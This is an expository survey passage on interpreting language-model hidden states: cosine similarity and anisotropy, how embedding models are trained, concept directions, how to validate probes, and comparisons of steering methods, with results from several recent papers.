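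Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to individual coordinates. In the late layers of four models, between one and five coordinates drove the cosines. One coordinate in the last layer of XLNet had an average value of 180, while the other 767 averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Together, those 767 give a vector of length 21 or so. Two unrelated hidden states would thus have a cosine of about

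180² / (180² + 21²) ≈ 0.99

A large coordinate that hardly varies pushes all cosines towards 1 but barely changes their order, whereas a coordinate that varies a lot can determine the order by itself. In layer 11 of BERT, removing a single coordinate changed the cosines so much that the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

These coordinates mattered much less to the models' predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting them to zero had almost no effect on the predicted words. Their values often depended on whether the token was a full stop or came first in the text, so the cosines partly measured punctuation and position. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the hidden states by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This made the cosines agree better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. Subtracting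 the average alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the problem was the coordinates' variance.

Hidden states in newer models also tend to point in similar directions. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, the average cosine between randomly chosen hidden states was 0.99, and in some layers two directions accounted for 98% of the variance. This did not seem to harm the models. After training on tasks in English, the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models performed best on the same tasks in other languages.

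Even when the cosines averaged 0.99, their order was informative. For each token, Holmström and colleagues found the five nearest neighbours by cosine and measured how readily these came from other languages. Across the 21 models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance on tasks in other languages. Subtracting the average hidden state before computing the cosines changed the measure by only 0.003 on average.

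Their probes also show how much information a similarity score can miss. In the layers where two directions held nearly all the variance, a probe restricted to those directions identified a token's language no better than chance, while a probe on the remaining directions was 96% to 99% accurate.

### When cosine agrees with human ratings

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested more directly when cosine fails, using 19 models and seven collections of sentence pairs. Three collections contained graded ratings of similarity, and the others had labels for paraphrase or for whether one sentence implies the other. Parupudi divided the models by whether a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, and calculated rank correlations between scores and labels:

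| | One coordinate above 1% (9 models) | None above 1% (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative | +0.055 | +0.001 |
| Change with the raw dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

The best alternatives limit the influence of large values, for example by comparing the rank order of the coordinates. The raw dot product was the worst of the 19 measures, so including the lengths of these vectors made the results worse.

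A high average cosine turned out to be a poor predictor of problems with cosine rankings. Random pairs average 0.70 in E5-large, a text-embedding model, and 0.57 in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. But the largest coordinate accounts for only 0.2% of the variance in E5-large, compared with 15% in Qwen2.5-7B, where the best alternative improved on cosine by 0.067. The assumption about a shared component therefore seems to matter least of the four for ranking, though it matters more for interpreting a single score.

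To test whether dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the ten with the most variance. In the first group, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and most of the alternatives' advantage disappeared. Removing ten random directions hardly reduced that advantage. In the second group, removing the top ten slightly lowered the correlation because those directions carried useful information there. So it makes sense to check for dominant coordinates before removing anything.

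Most models trained on cosine were in the second group, but E5-Mistral, which was also trained on cosine, was in the first. Multilingual BERT was in the second group even though it was not trained on cosine.

The results also depend on what counts as similar. In the second group, cosine correlated at 0.857 with human ratings on one standard collection. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but in a different order, the correlation was only 0.236. The sentences in such a pair are similar in topic, and cosine apparently captures this much better than the difference in what they assert.

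### How text-embedding models learn their scores

The developers of current text-embedding models train them directly on cosine. They usually start from a language model and show it a query together with one passage that answers it and many that do not. The loss for one query is

−ln (*e*^(*s*⁺/τ) / sum of *e*^(*s*/τ) over all candidates)

where *s* is the cosine between the query and a candidate, *s*⁺ is the cosine for the correct passage, and τ is a small number called the temperature. This is the softmax from next-token prediction with passages in place of tokens.

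Sentence vectors can also be trained without such comparisons. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a paper on ancient languages, contrasts the comparison-based loss with one that trains a model to rebuild a sentence from its vector. The rebuilding loss does not directly constrain cosines.

Models differ in how they get one vector from many tokens. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds an end-of-text token and uses its last-layer hidden state. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages the final hidden states of all tokens and applies a linear map to the result. Both train with cosine similarity, and *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) follows the Qwen3 loss with a temperature of 0.02. Qwen3 Embedding also takes a task description before each query, so the same question can have different neighbours in different tasks.

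The temperature is necessary because cosines only range from −1 to 1. Without it, a passage with a cosine of 1 would be only *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as one with a cosine of −1. If there were 1,000 wrong passages with a cosine of 0, a correct passage with a cosine of 1 would get a probability of only 0.3%. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) multiplies cosines by 100, equivalent to a temperature of 0.01, and reports that this scale was crucial.

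This loss does not require vectors of length 1, because the cosine divides by the lengths. The linear map at the end of Gemini Embedding does not produce a fixed length by itself, but Parupudi notes that several of the tested models already scale their output to length 1. If a model was trained on cosine, users can safely scale its vectors to length 1 themselves, since this does not change the cosine. Bouhsine's warning about scaling after training applies to models trained on dot products.

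Gemini Embedding produces vectors of 3,072 numbers, but Lee and colleagues also trained the first 768 and the first 1,536 to work on their own. Dropping numbers from a vector of length 1 normally reduces its length, so users who want to compare the shortened vectors by dot product should rescale them to length 1.

### Why 0.8 in one model is not 0.8 in another

Adding the same amount to every cosine does not change this loss, just as adding 5 to every token's score did not change the toy model's probabilities. Training therefore rewards a gap between the cosines of correct and wrong passages, whatever their level. At a temperature of 0.02, a gap of 0.1 makes the correct passage *e*⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable as a wrong one, whether the cosines are 0.8 and 0.7 or 0.3 and 0.2.

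The resulting levels differ widely. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine *m* of random pairs equals the squared length of the average vector. If each vector's departure from this average is perpendicular to it, subtracting the average changes a cosine of *s* into

(*s* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

With Parupudi's averages for three text-embedding models, a score of 0.8 becomes:

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | 0.8 after subtracting the average |
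|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| BGE-large | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| E5-large | 0.70 | 0.34 |

In GPT-2, where random sentences average 0.996, two sentences with a score of 0.8 would be unusually dissimilar.

A cosine threshold that is sensible in one model can therefore be useless in another. Zhang and colleagues selected training pairs for Qwen3 Embedding by keeping those with a cosine above 0.7. In E5-large, about half of all random pairs would exceed 0.7, if their cosines are spread evenly around the average.

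The conversion in the table is approximate, and the averages depend on the texts in the sample. A more reliable method is to collect pairs of texts that people have labelled as similar or not, then fit a curve for each model that maps its score to the proportion of pairs labelled similar. If the curve always rises, it does not change how the model ranks texts.

### Concept directions and human associations

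Cosines can also compare two concept directions, though Garg and colleagues' construction shows that concepts can be unrelated even when their cosine is 0.9. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) tested whether such cosines match human judgements. It used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as soft to hard or beautiful to ugly. Each word received about 24 ratings per scale.

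For each of 32 scales, Kozlowski and Boutyline took ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", and averaged the differences between their middle-layer vectors to get a direction. Taking differences removes any component that all words share. They then projected the vectors of the 360 words onto each direction. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the projections correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to above 0.8. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

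The cosines between the directions also tended to match correlations in the survey. If people who rated a word as beautiful also tended to rate it as soft, the directions for beauty and softness tended to have a positive cosine. Three dimensions explained more than 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the directions had been perpendicular and equally long, three dimensions would have explained only about 9%.

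These overlaps affect what the models do. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models which of two opposites they associated with a word, while adding a different scale's direction to that word's hidden states. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, could make "soft" a more likely answer. Such side effects were larger when the cosine between the two directions was higher, though all effects were weaker in the 70B model.

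If both sets of opposites also differ in pleasantness, both averages will contain a pleasantness component, and adding either direction will shift answers on the other scale. The results therefore do not establish that the model stores beauty and softness along overlapping feature vectors.

The human ratings also measure association, which differs from similarity of meaning. People may associate beauty with softness, but a diamond can be both beautiful and hard. The causal inner product would make the directions for beauty and softness perpendicular, which is useful for changing one concept without affecting the other. The ordinary cosine preserves the association that people report.

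## What shows that a hidden state encodes a concept

The 360 rated words show that projections can agree with human judgement on average. Whether one particular hidden state encodes a concept is a different question, and the answer depends on what "encodes" means. Researchers use the word for at least three claims. For positive sentiment, they are:

- Correlation: the reading tends to be higher for positive texts than for negative ones.
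- Recovery: the reading identifies positive texts with a stated accuracy, on a stated kind of text.
- Use: the model's later computation depends on the reading, so changing it changes the output to match.

Correlation is a very weak requirement. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures it by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If half of all texts are positive, the uncertainty about one text's sentiment is 1 bit. A reading whose sign matches the sentiment 60% of the time reduces this by only 0.03 bits, but still counts as carrying information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the hidden states of models such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the sentence itself. The model computes them from the sentence, so they cannot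 contain more, and different sentences almost always produce different hidden states, so hardly any information is lost. By this standard, hidden states encode everything anyone could work out from the text.

Recovering a concept from a hidden state requires a simple readout, such as one dot product, and a limit on the readout's errors. Under the definition in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a complete claim might be that a given readout vector and threshold, applied to layer 6 of Pythia 2.8B, correctly determine whether the first name is Michael in at least 95% of Wikipedia sentences that contain a full name.

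The second part of the survey's definition covers whether the model uses a concept, and it applies only to concepts that meet the first part. To test for use, a researcher makes a specified change to the hidden state, such as adding a multiple of a vector, and checks whether the output changes as expected for that concept. A probe tests only how the text affects the hidden state, while the "king" to "queen" intervention tests how the hidden state affects the output, though only in the last layer.

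### Getting the concept wrong

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding argues that a hidden state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, later layers use that information, and the state can also represent the property incorrectly. Her example of an error is BERT rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Perhaps the model treated "waltzes" as a verb, but that explanation makes sense only if a hidden state can represent a noun as a verb. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the text as though the text had a property it lacks.

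*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains a well-known notion of information from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. Mutual information doesn't have this restriction, because it describes a tendency across many texts and allows exceptions.

Suppose a text is about Michelle Jordan, and the hidden state at "Jordan" has a high Michael reading. If the model then writes "he" and mentions the Chicago Bulls, it has probably misidentified the person, and the reading correctly reflects that error. If the model continues sensibly about Michelle, the reading is wrong, perhaps because of interference. A probe's accuracy cannot distinguish the two cases, because it is measured only against the correct labels, not against what the model writes next.

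Yetman rejects Harding's requirement because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver can cross Toronto by highway with a map that is right only about the highways, and someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably go the wrong way. Yetman instead requires that the state play a causal role in behaviour that stays reliable when conditions change slightly. Yetman's argument is a reasonable objection to including misrepresentation in a definition, but anyone who tests a reading still needs to know what would count as an error, because a rule that counts every reading of 1 as correct can't be tested.

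### From a reading to a probability

A logistic probe converts a reading into a probability:

probability of the concept = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−x))

When **w** · **h** is 1, the probability that the concept is present can be low or high, depending on the constant b. If b is −4, the probability is σ(−3), or 5%. If b is 1, it is σ(2), or 88%.

In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) writes the formula as σ(α(reading − τ)). The threshold τ is the reading at which the probability is 50%, and α determines how steeply the probability rises around τ. With a threshold of 0.5, a reading of 1 gives 73% if α is 2 and 99% if α is 10. Xiong also proves that subtracting a single baseline **c** from every hidden state makes every threshold zero if the dot product of **c** with each concept's direction equals that concept's threshold.

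The constant b also depends on how common the concept was among the training examples. If half of them contained it but only 1% of texts in use do, b must be lowered by ln 99, or about 4.6. For an original b of 1, a reading of 1 then gives a 7% probability that the text contains the concept, instead of 88%. This correction assumes that the distribution of readings is the same in use as in training, both for texts with the concept and for texts without it.

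### Rare concepts

To set a threshold for a yes-or-no decision, one collects readings from labelled texts and chooses the value that gives the most acceptable mix of errors. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, simulate such readings with two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for texts without the concept and 2 for texts with it. If both kinds of text are equally common, the threshold with the fewest errors happens to be 1. The last two columns give the percentage of positive results that are correct:

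| Threshold | Texts with the concept found | Correct if half have it | Correct if 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 98% | 33% |
| 3.3 | 10% | 99.5% | 67% |

When 100 of 10,000 texts contain the concept, a threshold of 1 finds 84 of them but also accepts about 1,570 texts that don't contain it. Raising the threshold removes most of these false positives, but also most of the true positives.

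Papers often report the AUROC, which hides this problem because it does not depend on a threshold or on how common the concept is. The AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept has a higher reading than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the two bell curves it is 0.92, even in the worst case above, where 95% of the positives are false.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, therefore includes a second test in which only about 1% of the texts contain the concept. Wu and colleagues choose each threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines the percentage of positives that are correct with the percentage of concept texts found. For the bell curves, that threshold is about 0.85 when half the texts have the concept and about 2.5 when 1% do. The best F1 score falls from 0.84 to 0.32, although the readings have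 not changed. Wu and colleagues also rescale each concept's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the test texts, so a score of 1 in *AxBench* means only that no other text in the set scored higher.

Labels can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen used the tags on Stack Exchange posts as labels for sparse-autoencoder features. A post tagged "PhD" may mention Europe without having the tag "Europe", so a feature that correctly detects Europe there counts as a false positive. They got much better matches by scoring the features as if only one post in a thousand had the tag. This favours high thresholds, which pick out posts where a topic comes up repeatedly. Some of any probe's apparent false positives may be due to missing labels.

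### Does a higher reading mean more of the concept?

Researchers commonly assume that a larger projection onto a concept's direction means the input shows more of the concept. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), for example, scores inputs this way. A larger projection can also mean that the concept is more likely to be present, or it can be unrelated to the concept.

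In the bell-curve example, the concept is either present or absent, as a first name would be. If both kinds of text are equally common, the odds that the concept is present are *e*^(2 × reading − 2) to 1. The odds are even at a reading of 1 and about 55 to 1 at a reading of 3. The higher reading is much stronger evidence that the concept is present, but it does not mean the text contains three times as much of it.

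Sentiment comes in degrees, but training a probe only on the labels "positive" and "negative" doesn't require it to distinguish mild praise from enthusiasm. Testing whether it does requires texts that everyone agrees are positive but that differ in intensity. Kozlowski and Boutyline found correlations with human ratings, which are evidence of this sort because people had rated the words on scales.

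Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, separated a model's uncertainty from the label a probe predicts. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions and recorded each model's most likely answer and five randomly sampled ones. The probe had to predict whether all six answers would be wrong. When they were, a wrong answer counted as confident if at least four of the five samples repeated it, and as uncertain if at most two did. Both groups had the same label, but the probe flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, by 21 to 32 percentage points, so its output partly reflected uncertainty. The spread of the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer distinguished the two groups at least as well as the probe did.

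The dot product can also rise for reasons unrelated to degree or confidence, such as interference from other concepts or a longer hidden state. For days of the week, which are arranged in a circle, it can rise because the hidden state encodes a neighbouring day.

For sparse autoencoders, the activation function makes low readings harder to interpret. The autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used have a learned threshold for each feature. If the threshold is 2, a value of 1.9 becomes 0, while 2.1 stays 2.1. An activation of 0 can therefore come from any value below the threshold, even a strongly negative one. Above the threshold, strong and weak activations may still have different causes. Researchers can test this by sampling texts from several ranges of activation, not only the highest, and checking how well the feature's label fits each group. If the weakly activating texts contain mild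 forms of the concept, the activation measures degree. If they mix correct and incorrect matches, it is closer to a measure of confidence.

Artificially raising the reading does not always add more of the concept either. Wu and colleagues added increasingly large multiples of a concept's vector at two layers in each model they tested. At the earlier layer, the concept became more prominent in the output and then less so, while at the later layer it mostly kept becoming more prominent. At both layers, the responses became less relevant to the user's instruction as the multiples grew.

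### Checking that the probe reads the model

A linear probe has one adjustable weight for each dimension of the hidden state. *AxBench* trains on 144 examples per concept, while the hidden states have more than 2,000 dimensions. With so many more weights than examples, a probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on examples left out of training.

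Even a probe that does well on test examples may only have memorised words, because the same words appear in the training examples. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) cites Hewitt and Liang's 2019 warning that a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden state encodes. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task, in which the researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" is always A and "dog" is always B, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising words. If it does almost as well on the control task as on the real one, its success on the real one is weak evidence about what the model encodes. *Transparency Helps* uses a different control, training the same probes on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing.

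*AxBench* includes a control classifier that only counts words and uses no language model. Its average AUROC is 0.914, compared with 0.942 for the best method based on hidden states. Most of the information about these concepts in the hidden states is therefore also available from the words in the texts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in their texts, which a language model wrote. A probe for "Golden Gate Bridge" could do well on such data by responding to "San Francisco".

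Testing a probe on new kinds of data is a good way to detect such shortcuts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary datasets and tested them on eight altered ones. Three were in a different language, three had altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were extreme versions of tests of grammar and logical implication. Logistic regression on the hidden states generally performed better on the altered datasets than a probe based on a single sparse-autoencoder feature. One might have expected the opposite, since the feature is supposed to respond to one concept and ignore the rest.

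### Steering truth and sentiment

Interventions test for use. Sadeghi and Becker compared reading and steering for two concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truth, the texts were correct and incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For sentiment, they were 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. In one layer slightly before the middle of each model, they tested a range of directions:

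**w** = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀), scaled to length 1

Here **μ**₁ and **μ**₀ are the average hidden states with and without the concept, Σ is the covariance within the two groups, and I is the identity matrix. If λ is very large, the covariance has little effect and **w** points in nearly the same direction as the difference between the averages. If λ is small, **w** gives less weight to directions along which the hidden states vary for reasons other than the concept.

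The team used each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector. For truth, they measured how much steering increased the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the odds of positive words against negative ones. They compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions for unrelated sentences by the same amount, because a direction could otherwise look effective just because it disrupts the model more.

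| | Best direction for reading | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, both concepts | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Steering effect, truth | 21% to 64% | 100% |
| Steering effect, sentiment | 99% to 111% | 100% |

The direction that best detected truth worked poorly for steering the model on truth. For sentiment, directions between the two directions in the table steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of averages. When Sadeghi and Becker took the probing and steering texts from the same source, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The best steering directions still lay closer to the difference of averages than the best probes did.

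The example of "cat" and "happy" shows why this can happen. If the two concepts occur independently, the difference of averages is the feature vector (1, 0). As λ shrinks, the formula approaches (0.8, −0.6), the readout vector for "cat" scaled to length 1. This vector equals 1.25 times the feature vector for "cat" minus 0.75 times the one for "happy", so adding it to a hidden state also makes the text less happy.

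Steering experiments need random directions as a control, just as probes need arbitrary labels. In the experiment with factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker pushed the models towards "unknown" along the difference of averages. Refusals to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points among the uncertain errors in the three models. A random direction with the same side effects raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the direction. Steering also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors for which one of the samples had been right. But a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, and there were at most 71 such errors in any model. In these cases, two answers were probably almost tied, so any push could change which one the model gave.

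### Readable but unused, and the reverse

A direction can pass every test for recovery and still have no effect on the output. For example, an early layer may write a concept along a direction and nothing may remove it, but no later layer takes a dot product with any vector that has a component along that direction. A probe can then read the concept perfectly, but changing it doesn't affect the output. Less extreme cases occur in practice, such as the categories of organisms that Sakata and colleagues could read in Qwen3 14B but could seldom change. However, an intervention can also fail for other reasons, such as a vector of the wrong length or a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

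An intervention can also succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use. Take a toy model with three coordinates:

- The first is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer reads it.
- The second is 0 for every real text, though a later layer would respond to it.
- The third is also 1 or −1, and the model uses it to choose its words.

The output score is twice the second coordinate plus the third. A positive text has the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and a score of 1, while a negative text has (−1, 0, −1) and a score of −1.

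The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives readings of 0.71 for positive texts and −0.71 for negative ones, so it separates them perfectly. To test for use, a researcher replaces the positive text's reading along this direction with the negative text's. This subtracts (1, 1, 0) from the hidden state and leaves (0, −1, 1). The new score is −2 + 1 = −1, the same as the negative text's. The direction passes the tests for recovery and use, but on real texts the score comes entirely from the third coordinate. The intervention worked because it gave the second coordinate a value that no real text produces.

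Changing the coordinates separately exposes the error. Changing only the first has no effect, while changing only the second has an effect even though that coordinate never varies with sentiment. The survey's definition alone does not exclude this case, because it lets the researcher choose the intervention. The researcher therefore also has to check that the altered hidden states resemble ones that real texts produce. The Othello experiment is partly protected against this problem because its altered hidden states led to moves that were legal on the altered board, which requires many tiles to have the right effect together.

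### Detection and steering across 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues compared methods on a much larger scale, with concepts taken from the published labels of sparse-autoencoder features. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. To measure steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score combines the three ratings so that a zero on any of them makes the total zero. These are averages over both models and layers:

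| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting means asking a language model whether a text contains the concept or instructing it to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for detection and steering at once.

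How well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers the model. The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of averages did, but its steering score was less than half as high. Choosing the sparse-autoencoder feature from labelled examples raised its detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

The difference of averages detects concepts much better on *AxBench* than in the experiments of Sadeghi and Becker, most likely because the data differ. Most of the texts without the concept in *AxBench* are responses to unrelated instructions, which differ from the concept texts in many ways. The true and false answers to the same question in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments are much more alike, so it matters more that the readout ignores irrelevant variation.

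Jørgensen and Hansen think *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the published labels describe many features badly. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to Stack Exchange tags, kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. For several forums, steering then came close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA, but it still did not match prompting. A random sample of features with their published labels did about as badly as in *AxBench*, which supports the criticism of the labels. However, they started with the features and looked for tags that fit them, so their result does not show how often an autoencoder will have a suitable feature for a concept chosen in advance.

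### One direction as an approximation

These results reasonably support a modest version of the claim about directions. One dot product separated true from false answers in three models with an AUROC of at least 0.96. A single direction trained by ReFT-r1 nearly matched LoRA's average steering score, even though LoRA changes weights throughout the model. Directions also carry over between models to some extent. Sadeghi and Becker translated them with linear maps fitted to neutral text. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, and the steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect.

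Concepts with many values are harder to capture. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested six, including animals, countries and days of the week. For each method of representing a concept, they drew points from the representation, moved the hidden state towards them and checked whether the model wrote about the concept and covered its full range of values. In Gemma 3 1B, a single direction based on a difference of averages scored 1.04 out of 2, while subspaces that pass through the average hidden state for the concept scored about 1.6. Drawing points at random around this average scored 1.39.

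The test puts single directions at a disadvantage because half of the multiples it draws are negative and so point away from the concept. Most of the gain also came from starting at the right average, and for most concepts it made little difference whether the subspace had one dimension or sixteen. This suggests that the main problem is treating the zero vector as the concept's baseline, rather than using too few directions. For days of the week in Gemma 3 27B, a curve through all seven days scored 1.93, compared with 1.87 for prompting and 1.33 for a single direction. In the larger models, however, prompting had the highest average score across all six concepts.

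Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how well a single vector describes the effect of a change of context. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and then into prompts about, for example, the feelings or situations that a word evokes. If a constant vector fully described the change, every word's hidden state would move in the same direction. Across 23 models, the movements typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random movements. Adding the average vector is therefore a fair approximation for many words, but it leaves out a large part of each word's movement. The deviations tend to be larger for abstract words than for concrete ones, so a single vector should work less well for "justice" than for "hammer".
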